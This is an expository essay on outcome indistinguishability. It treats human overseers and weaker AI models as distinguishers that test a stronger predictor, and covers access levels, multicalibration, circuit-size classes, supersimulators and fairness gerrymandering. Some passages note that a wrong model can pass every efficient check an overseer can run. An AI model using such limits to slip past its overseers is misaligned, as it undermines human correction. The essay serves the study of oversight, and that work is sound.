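# Modelling Human Overseers and Weaker Models as Distinguishers in Indistinguishability Guarantees

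## What an indistinguishability guarantee says

An indistinguishability guarantee states that no test in a given class can distinguish the outcomes that a predictive model's predictions would generate from the outcomes that really occur. The idea comes from cryptography and complexity theory, where a string of bits counts as pseudorandom if no efficient computation can distinguish it from coin flips. Applied to prediction, it gives people a way to examine probabilities that nobody can check one at a time. If a human overseer, or a weaker AI model that checks a stronger one, is to rely on the guarantee, the class of tests has to represent that checker, and several quite different classes could plausibly do so.

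### Real and simulated outcomes

A predictor is a function that gives each individual case a probability that some outcome occurs, such as a patient surviving five years or a borrower repaying a loan. The meaning of this probability is an old puzzle, because each event happens only once. *Outcome Indistinguishability* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2020), which introduced the guarantee, considers two readings. The first treats the probability as a frequency. If patients are sorted by age and tumour shape, 0.7 means that seven in ten patients of that type survive. This reading works when descriptions are coarse, but it fails once the record includes a genome, because every patient is then the only one of their type.

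On the other reading, Nature, the unknown real process that produces cases and their outcomes, assigns each patient a true probability and then draws the outcome from it. People observe only the outcomes, which cannot show even whether Nature uses probabilities strictly between 0 and 1 or is deterministic. Gopalan and Hu (2025) start their survey, *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, from the same difficulty, which is that closeness to the true probabilities is the obvious standard for a predictor but nobody can measure it directly.

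Outcome indistinguishability gets around this by treating the predictor as a simulator. It simulates an outcome for a real case by tossing a coin biased to the predictor's probability for that case. Repeating this many times gives two sets of case-and-outcome pairs with the same kinds of cases, one with real outcomes and one with simulated outcomes. An observer who cannot tell the sets apart has no grounds in the data for rejecting the predictor.

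The definition then has to fix who the observer is. A distinguisher, or test, is an algorithm that receives a case and an outcome, sometimes with information about the predictor, and outputs 0 or 1. Its distinguishing advantage is the gap between how often it outputs 1 on real outcomes and how often it does so on simulated ones. Choose a class 𝒜 of tests and a tolerance ε. A predictor p satisfies (𝒜, ε)-outcome indistinguishability, or OI, if every test A in 𝒜 obeys

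| Pr[A(i, o; p) = 1] − Pr[A(i, õ; p) = 1] | ≤ ε

Here i is a random case from Nature, o is its real outcome, and õ is a simulated outcome that equals 1 with probability p(i). The p after the semicolon stands for whatever access the test has to the predictor.

A distinguisher's output of 1 does not mean that the predictor has passed or failed. Dwork and colleagues contrast their distinguishers with the tests in the older literature on weather forecasting, where a higher chance of passing is always better for the forecaster. Under OI, a predictor fails if its simulated outcomes produce a 1 too often, just as it does if they produce a 1 too rarely. Their example is a distinguisher that compares outcome rates in two groups and outputs 1 more often the closer the rates are. If the groups actually differ, a predictor that makes them look alike will make a 1 more likely, which counts against it.

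The guarantee compares outcomes rather than comparing the predictor's probability with Nature's. Dwork and colleagues also examine the second comparison, which is a stronger requirement, and find it too strong. When Nature is close to deterministic, a very simple test with access to the true probabilities would force the predictor to be close to them, which is often infeasible. Nobody has the true probabilities to use in such a test anyway.

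A predictor can meet this weaker demand and still be far from the truth about every patient. Suppose half of all patients are certain to survive and half are certain to die, but no efficient computation can determine from a patient's file which group they are in. A predictor that gives everyone 0.5 then satisfies OI against all efficient tests, although each patient's true probability is 0 or 1.

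*Defensive Generation* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) extends the guarantee from yes-or-no outcomes to outcomes with many possible values, including the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. In that example, the case is the text so far, and the tests are linear functions of the features that a frozen Transformer (a language model whose training has stopped) computes from it. One model's features therefore determine the class of tests that another model must pass. After T tokens, the average gap for any such test of bounded size shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, however the text arises.

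### Four levels of access

Dwork and colleagues explain the role of access with the example of a medical board auditing a program that estimates patients' chances of surviving five years under a given treatment. The board receives historical files, each with a five-year outcome, and the outcomes are either real or simulated from the program's estimates. The board is the distinguisher, and how well it can tell real outcomes from simulated ones depends on what else it is allowed to see.

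Under no-access OI, the board has only the file and the outcome, so a test has the form A(i, o). Under sample-access OI, it also has the program's estimate for that patient, and the test becomes A(i, o, p(i)). Oracle-access OI lets the board run the program on any patient, including patients outside the sample. For example, it could change one laboratory value in a file and see how much the estimate changes. Under code-access OI, the board has the program's full code.

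Each level includes the ones before it. A board that has the estimates can ignore them. A board that can query the program can query it on the patient in the file, and a board that has the code can run it, if it has enough computing power. The guarantee therefore gets stronger with each level, though at the upper two the predictor may have to be far larger to satisfy it.

The formal test in the definition receives a single file, but a real board reads a stack of them. Dwork and colleagues connect the two cases by replacing real outcomes with simulated ones a file at a time. The board's advantage on the whole stack is the sum of its advantages at each step, so if single-file tests have advantage at most ε/m, tests on m files have advantage at most ε. This requires a class of tests rich enough for a single-file test to fill in the rest of the stack by itself. The bound grows with the number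 of files, so even with a tolerance of 0.01 per file, the argument gives no guarantee for a board that reads a hundred files.

### A worked example

Suppose the patients fall into two groups of equal size. In group one 80% survive, and in group two 40% do. The program gives every patient a 0.6 probability of survival.

The simplest test outputs 1 whenever the patient survives. On real outcomes it outputs 1 with probability 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.6. On simulated outcomes the probability is also 0.6, so the test's advantage is zero. The program is even calibrated in the ordinary sense, since 60% of the patients who receive a prediction of 0.6 survive. Gopalan and Hu point out that perfect calibration is an indistinguishability property for tests that receive the prediction and the outcome but no description of the case. They also note that it is a weak requirement, since always predicting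 the overall average satisfies it.

Now let the test output 1 when the patient is in group one and survives. This happens with probability 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 on real outcomes and 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 on simulated ones, so the advantage is 0.1. The program's error within group one is 0.2, twice the advantage, because only half of the patients are in that group. In general, the advantage of such a test equals the group's share of the population times the error within the group. An error of 0.2 in a group that makes up 1% of patients gives an advantage of only 0.002, which a guarantee with ε = 0.01 allows.

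A better test outputs 1 for patients in group one who survive and for patients in group two who die. It outputs 1 with probability 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7 on real outcomes and 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5 on simulated ones, an advantage of 0.2. No test without access to the predictor can have a larger advantage, because the maximum is the average distance between the predictor and the true rates, which here is 0.2.

The same comparison can be run as a statistical procedure on real data. Chen and Lei (2026), in *Evaluating Black-Box Classifiers via Stable Adaptive Two-Sample Inference*, keep the features of each case, draw a second outcome from the model under evaluation, and train an ordinary classifier on part of the data to separate real pairs from simulated ones. They then measure the share of comparisons in the remaining data in which a simulated pair scores higher than a real one. A share near one half means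 that the classifier has not learned to tell them apart. For the two-group program, the best possible classifier would reach 0.61 if ties count as half. A trained classifier can be useful even if it falls short of the best possible one, since it only has to find some difference. But a share near one half may reflect a weak classifier as easily as a good model.

### Right on average, or right at every prediction

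The two lower access levels correspond to two older notions from research on algorithmic fairness. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) defines both in terms of a collection 𝒞 of possibly overlapping groups of people.

Multiaccuracy requires that, for each group S in 𝒞, the mean prediction over S lies within α of the actual rate of the outcome in S. The program that gives everyone 0.6 has an error of 0.2 under this definition if 𝒞 contains group one. Some later papers, including Kim, Ghorbani and Zou's *Multiaccuracy* (2018), use arbitrary test functions instead of groups and do not divide by group size, so the same failure would count as an error of 0.1. How reassuring a stated error of 0.05 is therefore depends on the convention.

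Suppose a new version of the program corrects the average prediction for group one, where every patient's true survival rate is 0.8. It predicts 0.6 for half of these patients and 1.0 for the other half, split by something irrelevant, such as whether the file number is odd. The errors cancel, so the mean prediction is 0.8. The test "in group one and survives" therefore outputs 1 with probability 0.4 on both real and simulated outcomes, and its advantage is zero. But a doctor who relies on these predictions will underestimate the chance of survival for the first half and treat survival as certain for the second, a fifth of whom will die.

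Multicalibration rules this out. It requires that, within every group in 𝒞, about a fraction v of the cases that receive probability v have the outcome. In the version that Dwork and colleagues use, "about" means within α, and the requirement skips any prediction value whose share of the group is below α divided by the number of different values the predictor uses in that group, so the skipped cases add up to at most a fraction α of the group. Without some such exemption, nobody could learn a multicalibrated predictor from a modest amount of data. The repaired program fails by 0.2 at both of its values, because patients who receive 0.6 and patients who receive 1.0 both survive at a rate of 0.8.

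The board needs to see the predictions to catch the failure. The test "in group one, survives, and the program gave 0.6" outputs 1 with probability 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20 on real outcomes and 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.15 on simulated ones, an advantage of 0.05. Dividing the advantage by 0.25, the share of patients the test concerns, recovers the error of 0.2. A board without the predictions could find this error only if its class included the group "odd file numbers in group one", which nobody would think to include.

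Calibrated multiaccuracy, which requires a predictor to be multiaccurate for the groups and calibrated over the whole population, is stronger than multiaccuracy but weaker than multicalibration. In *How Global Calibration Strengthens Multiaccuracy*, Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues (2025) find that multiaccuracy alone is rather weak, and that the combination is much stronger and takes similar computation. For example, a program might predict a survival rate of 0.5 for half the patients in each of two equal groups and 0.7 for the other half. In the first group, every patient's true rate is 0.6. In the second, the true rate is 0.4 for patients who receive 0.5 and 0.8 for those who receive 0.7. The predictions are right on average in both groups, and they are calibrated over the whole population, where patients who receive 0.5 survive half the time and those who receive 0.7 survive 70% of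 the time. But they are not calibrated within the first group, where patients survive 60% of the time whichever prediction they receive.

### From groups to tests and back

The examples have moved freely between groups and tests, and Dwork and colleagues prove that this is legitimate.

The worked example turned a group into a test. For a group S, the test outputs 1 if the case is in S and the outcome is 1. Its advantage is the share of cases in S times the multiaccuracy error on S. So if the smallest group in the collection has share γ, no-access OI with tolerance α × γ against these tests guarantees multiaccuracy with error at most α.

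In the other direction, one test becomes two groups. The first contains every case on which the test outputs 1 if the outcome is 1, and the second contains every case on which it outputs 1 if the outcome is 0. For example, if a member of the board flags a file when the patient is over 80 and survived, or under 40 and died, the two groups are the over-80s and the under-40s. The test's advantage is at most the sum of the predictor's errors on its two groups, so multiaccuracy with error ε/2 on such groups guarantees no-access OI with tolerance ε. This bound holds because replacing real outcomes with simulated ones changes only the chance that the outcome is 1, so the test can detect the replacement only if the predicted rate is wrong in at least one of its groups.

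The construction for sample-access OI is the same, except that the tests also use the prediction. Dwork and colleagues first round the predictions to a grid of m values. A group and a grid value u then give a test that checks whether the individual is in the group, the outcome is 1, and the prediction is u. Conversely, each test gives two groups for each grid value. No-access OI therefore matches multiaccuracy, and sample-access OI matches multicalibration.

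Converting between multicalibration and sample-access OI loses some accuracy. To guarantee multicalibration with error α, sample-access OI needs a tolerance as small as α² × γ / m, where γ is the smallest group's share of the population and m is the number of prediction values. With α = 0.1, γ = 0.1 and m = 10, that is one in ten thousand. The other direction loses much less, since multicalibration with error ε/4 on the right groups guarantees sample-access OI with tolerance ε. In both directions, deciding whether a case belongs to a group takes about as much computation as running the corresponding test, so a class of tests that people describe through groups can be compared directly with one that they describe through computations.

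### The choice of class

An indistinguishability guarantee covers only the tests in its class. If the class contains only the test "the outcome is 1", a predictor that gives everyone the overall average passes. Dwork and colleagues also consider a class with one test for every possible subset of the population. Only predictors close to Nature's true probabilities can satisfy OI against all of these tests, many of which require far more computation than anyone could carry out. A human overseer or a weaker model falls somewhere between these two classes. The example stipulates that the medical board is a distinguisher, but the definition doesn't specify which algorithms describe a real board, with its habits and limited time.

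There are several ways to choose the class of tests that stands for a human or a weaker model. The class can contain every computation below a certain circuit size, the number of elementary logic gates it needs, because any checker has limited computing power whatever its methods. People can also name the groups they care about, for example by combining a few recorded attributes such as age and diagnosis. Kim and colleagues use a simple learning algorithm to search for the predictor's errors, and the predictor passes if the search finds no large ones. A weaker model can also act as the checker by forecasting, case by case, how large the stronger model's error will be. Gollakota, Gopalan and colleagues (2025) prove in *When does a predictor know its own loss?* that beating the stronger model's own estimate of its error is equivalent to finding a failure of multicalibration. Another approach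 gives the tests information that the checker has and the predictor lacks, such as a doctor's observations of a patient whose X-ray the model has read. Finally, the person can be part of a protocol, for instance as the judge of a debate between two AI systems, and whatever the judge can work out with the debaters' help then counts as a test.

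## Checkers as computations below a size limit

A size limit describes a checker only by how much it can compute. Whoever states the guarantee picks a number s, and the class of checkers contains every test that a circuit of at most s gates can carry out.

### One class for every method

With this class, nobody has to foresee which test a checker will run. A medical board might compare age bands, follow a hunch about one hospital, or train a classifier on old files and apply it to new ones. If each of these tests takes at most s gates per file, a guarantee against all circuits of size s covers them all, as well as any later test within the same limit. Dwork and colleagues consider the extreme case of all efficient computations. Even a scientist who doubts that any simple model could describe Nature could not then refute the predictor through observation alone.

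Circuits can have facts built into them, so the class also covers checkers with a lot of experience. A doctor who has memorised the usual course of fifty rare diseases corresponds to a circuit containing those facts. When a weaker AI model acts as the checker, one run of the model on one file is also a circuit. Any class large enough to include that circuit also includes the circuits for every retrained version of the model and every instruction of similar length placed before the file, which are too many to list individually.

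The class includes some tests that nobody would want to list. In the earlier example, the program's errors in group one depended on whether the file number was odd, and a board without the predictions needed the group "odd file numbers in group one" to find the error. A circuit can check whether a number is odd by reading only its last binary digit, so the class includes this test even when s is very small.

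Built-in facts let a test that reads one file supply the contents of the others. The argument for boards that read many files requires this. If a circuit of size s reads a hundred files and the contents of ninety-nine are fixed, the result is a circuit of size at most s that reads one file. Dwork and Tankala (2026) use this step in *Efficient and Private Property Testing via Indistinguishability* to replace real labels with simulated ones. A short list of named groups generally does not allow this step.

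### Correcting a predictor until it passes

To be useful, a guarantee against so many tests must be achievable without a perfect predictor. Dwork and colleagues prove that a much simpler predictor is enough. For any Nature and any tolerance ε, some predictor with a circuit of size O(s/ε²) (at most a constant times s/ε²) satisfies no-access and sample-access OI against all tests of size s. The bound does not depend on how complicated Nature is.

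The proof is a procedure. Start with any predictor, look for a test that it fails, use that test to correct the predictor, and repeat. To turn a test A into a correction, define for each case i

h(i) = A(i, 1) − A(i, 0)

This equals 1 where the test outputs 1 only if the outcome is 1, and −1 where it outputs 1 only if the outcome is 0. It equals 0 where the outcome makes no difference to the test. If the outcome is 1 with probability q, the test outputs 1 with probability A(i, 0) + q × h(i). Going from simulated outcomes to real ones changes q from p(i) to Nature's true probability, p\*(i). Averaged over cases, the test's output therefore changes by

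E[(p\*(i) − p(i)) × h(i)]

So the distinguishing advantage is just the size of the correlation between h and the predictor's error. Suppose that this correlation is above ε. (If it is below −ε, use −h instead.) Now add εh to the predictor. Its squared distance from the truth becomes

E[(p\* − p − εh)²] = E[(p\* − p)²] − 2ε × E[(p\* − p)h] + ε² × E[h²]

The middle term subtracts more than 2ε², and the last term adds at most ε² because |h| never exceeds 1. Each correction therefore reduces the squared distance by more than ε². If a correction pushes a prediction below 0 or above 1, moving it back to the nearest end of the range brings it closer to the truth.

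The squared distance is at most 1 at the start and cannot fall below 0, so the procedure makes at most 1/ε² corrections. It stops when no test in the class has an advantage above ε, so the final predictor satisfies OI. Dwork and colleagues use a step of half the measured advantage and get a drop of at least 3ε²/4 per round, which changes only the constant in the bound.

The procedure runs for one round on the earlier program, which gives everyone 0.6. The test with the largest advantage, 0.2, has h equal to 1 in group one and −1 in group two. With ε = 0.1, the correction moves the predictions to 0.7 and 0.5. The true rates are 0.8 and 0.4, so the squared distance falls from 0.04 to 0.01. The same test now has an advantage of exactly 0.1, which is within the tolerance, so the procedure stops with the predictions for both groups still off by 0.1.

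The size bound follows from counting gates. Each correction adds two copies of a test circuit, one for each possible outcome, and a few gates for arithmetic. Tests with sample access also need the current prediction, but the circuit built so far already computes it. Tests that can query the predictor on other cases need extra copies of it, so the size grows much faster. If the procedure starts by predicting 0.5 for everyone, the squared distance is at most 1/4, so 25 corrections are enough for ε = 0.1. The final predictor then has roughly fifty times as many gates as the largest test. For ε = 0.01, the factor is about five thousand.

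These proportions suit a weaker model that checks a stronger one. In principle, a model fifty times the size of its checker is large enough to pass every test that anything of the checker's size could run. But the theorem only proves that such a predictor exists. It gives no reason to think that a particular trained model of that size is one, and finding the failed test in each round can be extremely hard.

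A size limit generous enough to cover every method is also hard to certify from data. Dwork and colleagues calculate that a simple version of the procedure, which uses fresh cases in every round, needs a number of labelled cases that grows as log(number of tests)/ε⁴. For circuits of size s, that logarithm is roughly s log s. For a million gates and ε = 0.1, the formula gives roughly 10¹¹ cases, more than ten times the world's population. Better methods need fewer, but they cannot bring the number down to a few thousand hospital records. A circuit of a million gates can memorise that many real outcomes, and it will then distinguish real from simulated outcomes on those records however good the predictor is.

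### Passing tests larger than the predictor

The predictor in this construction is larger than the tests it passes, and for years this seemed unavoidable. Dwork and Tankala review the older arguments, including one by Luca Trevisan, Madhur Tulsiani and Salil Vadhan, who proved an early form of the O(s/ε²) result in 2009. In that argument, the predictor has s′ gates, each case is described by n bits, and Nature is a function chosen at random from a family whose members each take about n × s′ gates to compute. With high probability, every function that s′ gates can compute has a correlation of at most 1/10 with the chosen one. A test that computes the chosen function and compares the result with the outcome will find a match every time for real outcomes, but only a little more than half the time for simulated ones. A test roughly n times the predictor's size can therefore distinguish simulated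 outcomes from real ones.

*From Pseudorandomness to Multi-Group Fairness and Back* (Dwork, Lin and colleagues, 2023) uses a related bound from cryptography to show that multiaccuracy has the same kind of limit. No small predictor can pass all tests of polynomial size, meaning those whose size grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

Dwork and Tankala avoid the 2009 barrier by fixing Nature before the predictor's size. The counterexample fixes the size first and then chooses a Nature for which the predictor fails. In their result, for every Nature, every power k and every ε, there is a size s and a predictor of size at most s such that no test of size up to sᵏ has an advantage above ε. They call such a predictor a supersimulator. The size s depends on Nature, but it never exceeds a bound that depends only on n, k and ε. With k = 100 and ε = 0.1, for example, a predictor of polynomial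 size passes all tests up to the hundredth power of its own size, even if no circuit of polynomial size comes close to computing Nature. The result was implicit in Dwork and colleagues' construction for tests that have access to the predictor's code.

The proof reuses the correction argument, starting with a predictor of size about n. If no test of size nᵏ detects an error in the predictor, the process stops. Otherwise, the test that detects an error is used to correct the predictor, whose size rises to about nᵏ, and the new predictor is checked against tests of size (nᵏ)ᵏ. Each correction still reduces the squared distance by more than ε², so after at most 1/ε² corrections the process must reach a predictor that passes every test of the size it is checked against.

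The counterexample is consistent with the theorem. For any predictor size, some Nature defeats every predictor of that size, but each Nature has some larger predictor that succeeds against it. The Nature in the counterexample takes about n × s′ gates to compute, so a predictor with slightly more gates can reproduce it exactly, and no test of any size can distinguish the two.

*Supersimulators* (Dwork and Tankala, 2025) draws a comparison with a result about neural networks. Minimising squared error over all networks of a given size produces a multicalibrated predictor, except at a limited number of unlucky sizes. Their number is limited for a similar reason: accuracy can make only so many large jumps as the network grows.

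Supersimulators also reduce the need to give tests access to the predictions, because a test larger than the predictor can compute them itself. As a result, Dwork and Tankala observe, a predictor that passes all somewhat larger tests is automatically close to calibrated and multicalibrated if its predictions are in steps of ε.

Dwork and colleagues had already pointed out that their theorems can be read in two ways, as proof that predictors can withstand very strong scrutiny or as proof that a wrong model can escape every efficient inspection. Supersimulators strengthen the second reading, because even an overseer with far more computing power than the model may be unable to find a large discrepancy. But the tolerance in these examples stays at 0.1, so a test that detects a smaller discrepancy, with an advantage of 0.05 for example, may well exist.

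The worst-case sizes are also impractically large. With k = 2 and ε = 0.1, the predictor's size after 25 failures would be n to the power of about 34 million. A table with an entry for every possible case reproduces Nature exactly and needs about 2ⁿ entries, so the bound is smaller than the table only if the description of a case is at least about a billion bits long. The search may end at the first or second size, but the theorem gives no way to know this beforehand. Supersimulators matter here mainly because they show that greater size alone does not guarantee that a checker will find the predictor's errors.

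### Are people bounded computations?

Indistinguishability guarantees apply to people only if their judgements are computations of limited size. *Logic and Complexity in Cognitive Science* begins with the Church-Turing thesis, according to which a Turing machine, an idealised computer, can carry out any mechanical procedure. A psychological version extends this to the human mind. Its critics include the philosopher J. R. Lucas, and some criticism appeals to learning in the limit, in which a learner keeps revising its guesses and never knows which one is final.

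Even if these objections are sound, they hardly apply to a checker who reads a finite file and answers yes or no. Any fixed rule for choosing the answer can be implemented by some circuit, though it may be just a huge table of answers, so the important question is how large the circuit has to be.

Van Rooij (2008), in *The Tractable Cognition Thesis*, examines the view in cognitive science that computational tractability constrains human cognitive capacities, because minds and brains have finite resources. *Parameterized Complexity of Theory of Mind Reasoning in Dynamic Epistemic Logic* divides the argument into two steps: people have limited resources for thinking, and their capacities are confined to what those resources can achieve in a realistic time. A process that needed millions of years, or more particles than the universe contains, could not explain anything people do. *From Empirical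 Problem-Solving to Theoretical Problem-Finding Perspectives on the Cognitive Sciences* also applies the constraint to artificial systems, so the same reasoning covers a weaker model.

The thesis needs a definition of "tractable". Computer scientists usually define it as computable in polynomial time, and applying this definition to the mind gives the P-Cognition thesis. In *Feasibilism, Explication, and the Cobham-Edmonds Thesis*, Ladha (2026) defends equating feasible computation with polynomial-time computation, but notes that this view has had much less scrutiny than the Church-Turing thesis and that many arguments for it show only that it is a useful assumption.

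Van Rooij finds P-Cognition too strict, because it may rule out true theories of what people do, and proposes fixed-parameter tractability instead. This allows the running time to grow very fast with some feature of the problem, provided that the feature stays small in practice and the time is polynomial in everything else. *Theory Before the Test* gives the example of an animal that forages at several sites. The general theory of what the animal computes is intractable, but it becomes tractable if the animal considers no more than five sites. *Tractability and the computational mind* describes several cases in which P-Cognition fails but the fixed-parameter version holds.

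Making the class of tests too narrow is the dangerous mistake, because it leaves out tests that people can run. A class that is too wide requires a larger predictor than necessary, but the guarantee still covers the checker. Van Rooij's objection to P-Cognition is therefore a reason not to equate human checkers with polynomial-time tests. A size limit s avoids the dispute over which definition of tractability is right. For example, if a judgement takes 2ᵏ × n² steps, where k is a feature that never exceeds 5 and n is 1,000, it takes at most 32 million steps, and s only has to be large enough for that.

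The thesis supports the claim that a limit exists but doesn't give its value. For example, nobody has used it to derive how many gates a circuit would need to simulate a doctor reading a file.

### Asymptotic bounds at human scale

Tractability concerns how the difficulty of a problem grows with input size, but people deal with inputs of modest size. *The Complexity of Human Computation* (Blum and Vempala, 2017) studies what people can compute in their heads and concludes that the distinction between polynomial and exponential time is irrelevant there. One of its examples is the question whether 91 is prime. A growth rate does not help predict how long a person will take to answer a question about one small number.

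*The Complexity of Human Computation* counts steps instead of using polynomial time as the limit. It models a person as a machine with a long-term memory and a short-term memory that holds only two or three chunks of information. It counts the work of preparation, such as memorising a rule, separately from the work of processing, which is applying the rule each time. Its main application is a method for computing passwords in one's head, for which it limits the attacker to 10²⁴ steps.

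A class of checkers built on Blum and Vempala's model would look very different from a class of small circuits. A member of the medical board who flags patients over 80 who survived has to memorise one age limit and make two quick checks per file, which takes little mental effort and only a small circuit. Keeping running survival counts for twenty groups also takes only a small circuit, but someone who can hold just three things in mind cannot do it. With a sheet of paper, the same person could do it easily. The model therefore suits an unaided person better than an overseer with a spreadsheet, whose limits also depend on the tools.

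Defenders of tractability argue that exponential growth matters even for fairly small inputs. Van Rooij (2018) compares the times for n² steps and 2ⁿ steps on the same machine. At n = 20 they are 0.04 seconds and 1.75 minutes. At n = 50, which could easily be the number of facts in a medical file, the first takes a quarter of a second and the second takes centuries. *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation* describes intractable problems as ones that demand astronomical resources for all but trivially small inputs. *A Note On Tractability and AI (2013)* defends fixed-parameter tractability on the ground that even exponential growth does little harm in a quantity that is sure to stay small.

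This answer works for exponential growth but not for polynomials with enormous powers. Of the two main theorems, the O(s/ε²) result holds for any particular s, and its proof gives modest constants, so it applies even at human scale. Blum and Vempala's objection does apply to the other, the supersimulator theorem, since "polynomially larger" may mean the hundredth power.

### Tests that no person would run

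The more serious objection is that the class contains many tests that no person would think of. A person can recognise a tumour in an image in a moment, but a circuit that does the same may need a great many gates. Any s large enough to include that circuit also includes long multiplications, elaborate statistical searches and countless arbitrary rules that no doctor would apply. Human difficulty also does not simply rise with computational difficulty, and *Tractability and the computational mind* includes a case of social reasoning in which it doesn't. No single value of s therefore separates the tests people can run from those they can't, so s can only serve as an upper limit on the size of the tests people can run.

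An upper limit on the size of a person's tests is enough for reassurance, because a predictor that passes every test up to size s also passes the small fraction of them that a person might run. The extra tests also have some value, as in the example of the odd file numbers, because people's ideas about where to look change and their software improves.

In their work on passwords, Blum and Vempala ask whether a person can mentally compute a function whose next answer an eavesdropper with a powerful computer can't predict, even after seeing many earlier answers. If people can do this, a developer could not always work out an overseer's test from a record of past verdicts, so covering a whole class of tests would be safer than guessing which one the overseer uses.

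Requiring a predictor to pass every test up to size s means that it may fail because of a test nobody would run, and that the evidence needed to certify it grows with s. A developer with limited data would do better to drop some of the irrelevant tests. The size limit also applies only to what a checker can compute from the file. A doctor who has met the patient may find an error that no circuit reading the file could detect, and a judge who hears two AI systems argue may reach conclusions that the judge would need far more than s gates to reach alone.

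## Checkers as people who name groups

A doctor on the medical board is more likely to think about groups of patients than about circuits. She may ask whether the program works for diabetics, patients over 80 or people from poorer districts. To build a class of tests directly from such questions, people write down a finite list of groups, and each group translates into tests as before.

### The case for a published list

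A developer can publish the list, and anyone who thinks it leaves out a group can name that group. Laws against discrimination already name attributes such as race and sex, and some companies have similar rules. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2018) mentions Facebook's policy on hate speech, which protected every combination of its listed attributes, so black women counted as a separate group. *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?* (Hansen, Devic and colleagues, 2024) notes that LinkedIn's production systems and outside audits of Facebook also build their groups from recorded features.

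A failed test on a named group is also easy to understand. If the program underestimates survival by 0.2 among women over 80, the hospital knows which predictions to distrust and what data to collect. It could learn neither from a failed test that exists only as a circuit of a million gates.

Checking the list also takes little data. Each test requires one average, and the main risk is that some group among many looks better or worse than it is by chance. The number of labelled cases needed to guard against this grows only with the logarithm of the list's length. About 33,000 cases suffice to estimate the advantages of 20 group tests to within 0.02, with 95% confidence in all the estimates at once, by a standard bound (Hoeffding's inequality). A million groups need about 88,000 cases, and covering all circuits of a million gates takes far more.

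Futami and Ishida (2026), in *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration*, prove that the growth stays logarithmic even when the auditor has only some confirmed positive cases and a larger set of unlabelled ones. A hospital that has confirmed some diagnoses but has not tested its other patients is in this position. This works because the rate in a group depends only on how the positive cases are distributed and on their overall share, which the auditor must know or estimate.

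The logarithm applies to the number of groups but not to their size, and a fixed tolerance still allows large errors in small groups. Learning also takes more data when groups are small. In Hébert-Johnson and colleagues' bound for learning a multicalibrated predictor, reducing the smallest group from 10% to 1% of the population multiplies the data requirement by about 32.

### Fairness gerrymandering

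A predictor can pass the test for every group on a sensible list and still fail badly on combinations of those groups. Kearns and colleagues call this fairness gerrymandering, and it can happen by accident or by design. Their example is a classifier that approves only black men and white women, in a population where race and sex are independent and evenly split. It approves half of each sex and half of each race, but no black women.

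The same thing can happen with probabilities. Suppose that sex and age are independent, that half the patients are women and that half are under 60. If "woman" and "under 60" both count as 0, and "man" and "60 or over" both count as 1, a patient survives exactly when the two values match. The survival rates are then:

| | Under 60 | 60 or over | All ages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 100% | 0% | 50% |
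| Men | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Everyone | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The program gives every patient a survival probability of 0.5, which is the exact survival rate among women, men, younger patients and older patients. The predictions are all the same, so seeing them doesn't help the board, and the program is even multicalibrated for these four groups. But it is wrong by 0.5 in each of the four intersections of sex and age. The test "woman under 60 who survives" has an advantage of 0.25 × 1 − 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125. A better test outputs 1 if a younger woman or older man survives, or if an older woman or younger man dies. It outputs 1 on every real case and on half of the simulated ones, so its advantage is 0.5.

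Kearns and colleagues report that standard machine learning methods produced similar violations in their experiments on real data. In *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, Popoola and Sheppard (2026) describe a measure designed to detect the same problem in explanations of models' decisions.

An obvious fix is to add the intersections to the list. Two attributes require only four more entries, but 18 yes-or-no attributes have about 260,000 full combinations. Kearns and colleagues point out that computation is a bigger obstacle than data. The amount of data needed grows only in proportion to the number of attributes, but they prove that searching a rich class for a failing group is equivalent to a learning problem that is hard in the worst case.

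Small groups are also a problem. Six evenly split, independent attributes are enough to bring every full combination below 2% of the population, and a tolerance of 0.02 places no constraint on groups that small. If the list includes only combinations of a few attributes, a version of the same example with more attributes still applies.

### Groups that a computation can identify

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues protect every sufficiently large group whose membership a computation of limited complexity can decide from the individual's data, so nobody has to list the groups. The protected class might contain, for example, every group defined by the values of four attributes, or every group defined by a small decision tree. With 100 yes-or-no attributes, there are about 63 million ways to choose four and fix their values.

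This matters because the people whom a predictor treats worst may form a group that nobody would have listed. Suppose members of a disadvantaged community repay loans less often than others, and a lender assigns them all the community's average repayment probability, which is low. The predictor is calibrated for the community, so listing the community as a group doesn't help the members who would repay and still can't get a loan. But if some combination of income and payment history identifies these members, a class that includes it forces the lender to predict accurately for them.

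The limit on computation also helps decide which complaints are reasonable. Once the outcomes are known, an auditor can always find a group that did better than predicted. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues imagine a forecast, made a year ahead, that gives each of ten winter days an 80% chance of rain in one city and a 20% chance in another. It then rains on eight days in the first city and on two in the second. The first city's mayor complains that the forecast gave her sunny days an 80% chance of rain but gave the other city's sunny days only 20%. But nobody could have distinguished her two sunny days from the rainy ones in advance, so the forecaster could not have treated them differently. The complaint would be fair if some feasible computation could have picked out the sunny days in advance.

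Hébert-Johnson and colleagues mention as another benefit that their approach does not single out groups by sensitive attributes, which can be illegal in some contexts. Legal considerations therefore do not always favour publishing a list of groups.

However, groups defined this way may mean nothing to anyone. Hansen and colleagues point out that the cases an imperfect predictor gets wrong also form a group. Deciding who belongs to it may be as complicated as the predictor itself, and requiring accuracy on it may amount to requiring perfect predictions. Limiting computation can exclude such extreme groups, but the definitions of those that remain may still be unreadable. In *An Algorithmic Framework for Bias Bounties*, Globus-Harris, Kearns and Roth (2022) automated the search for groups, and each group they found took two decision trees of depth seven to define.

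Unreadable groups, like the extra tests in a class of circuits, do no harm if the overseer's predictor passes. If it fails on one, the overseer knows that something is wrong but has no description she could give to a doctor or a regulator.

An automated search can still benefit the groups that people would name. Globus-Harris and colleagues compared their search with a procedure that trained a model for each of 11 demographic groups in turn, using census data from 13 US states. Although the search did not target these groups, its average error on them was only 0.018 higher than the procedure's, and its error was lower on five of the 11.

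### Bias bounties

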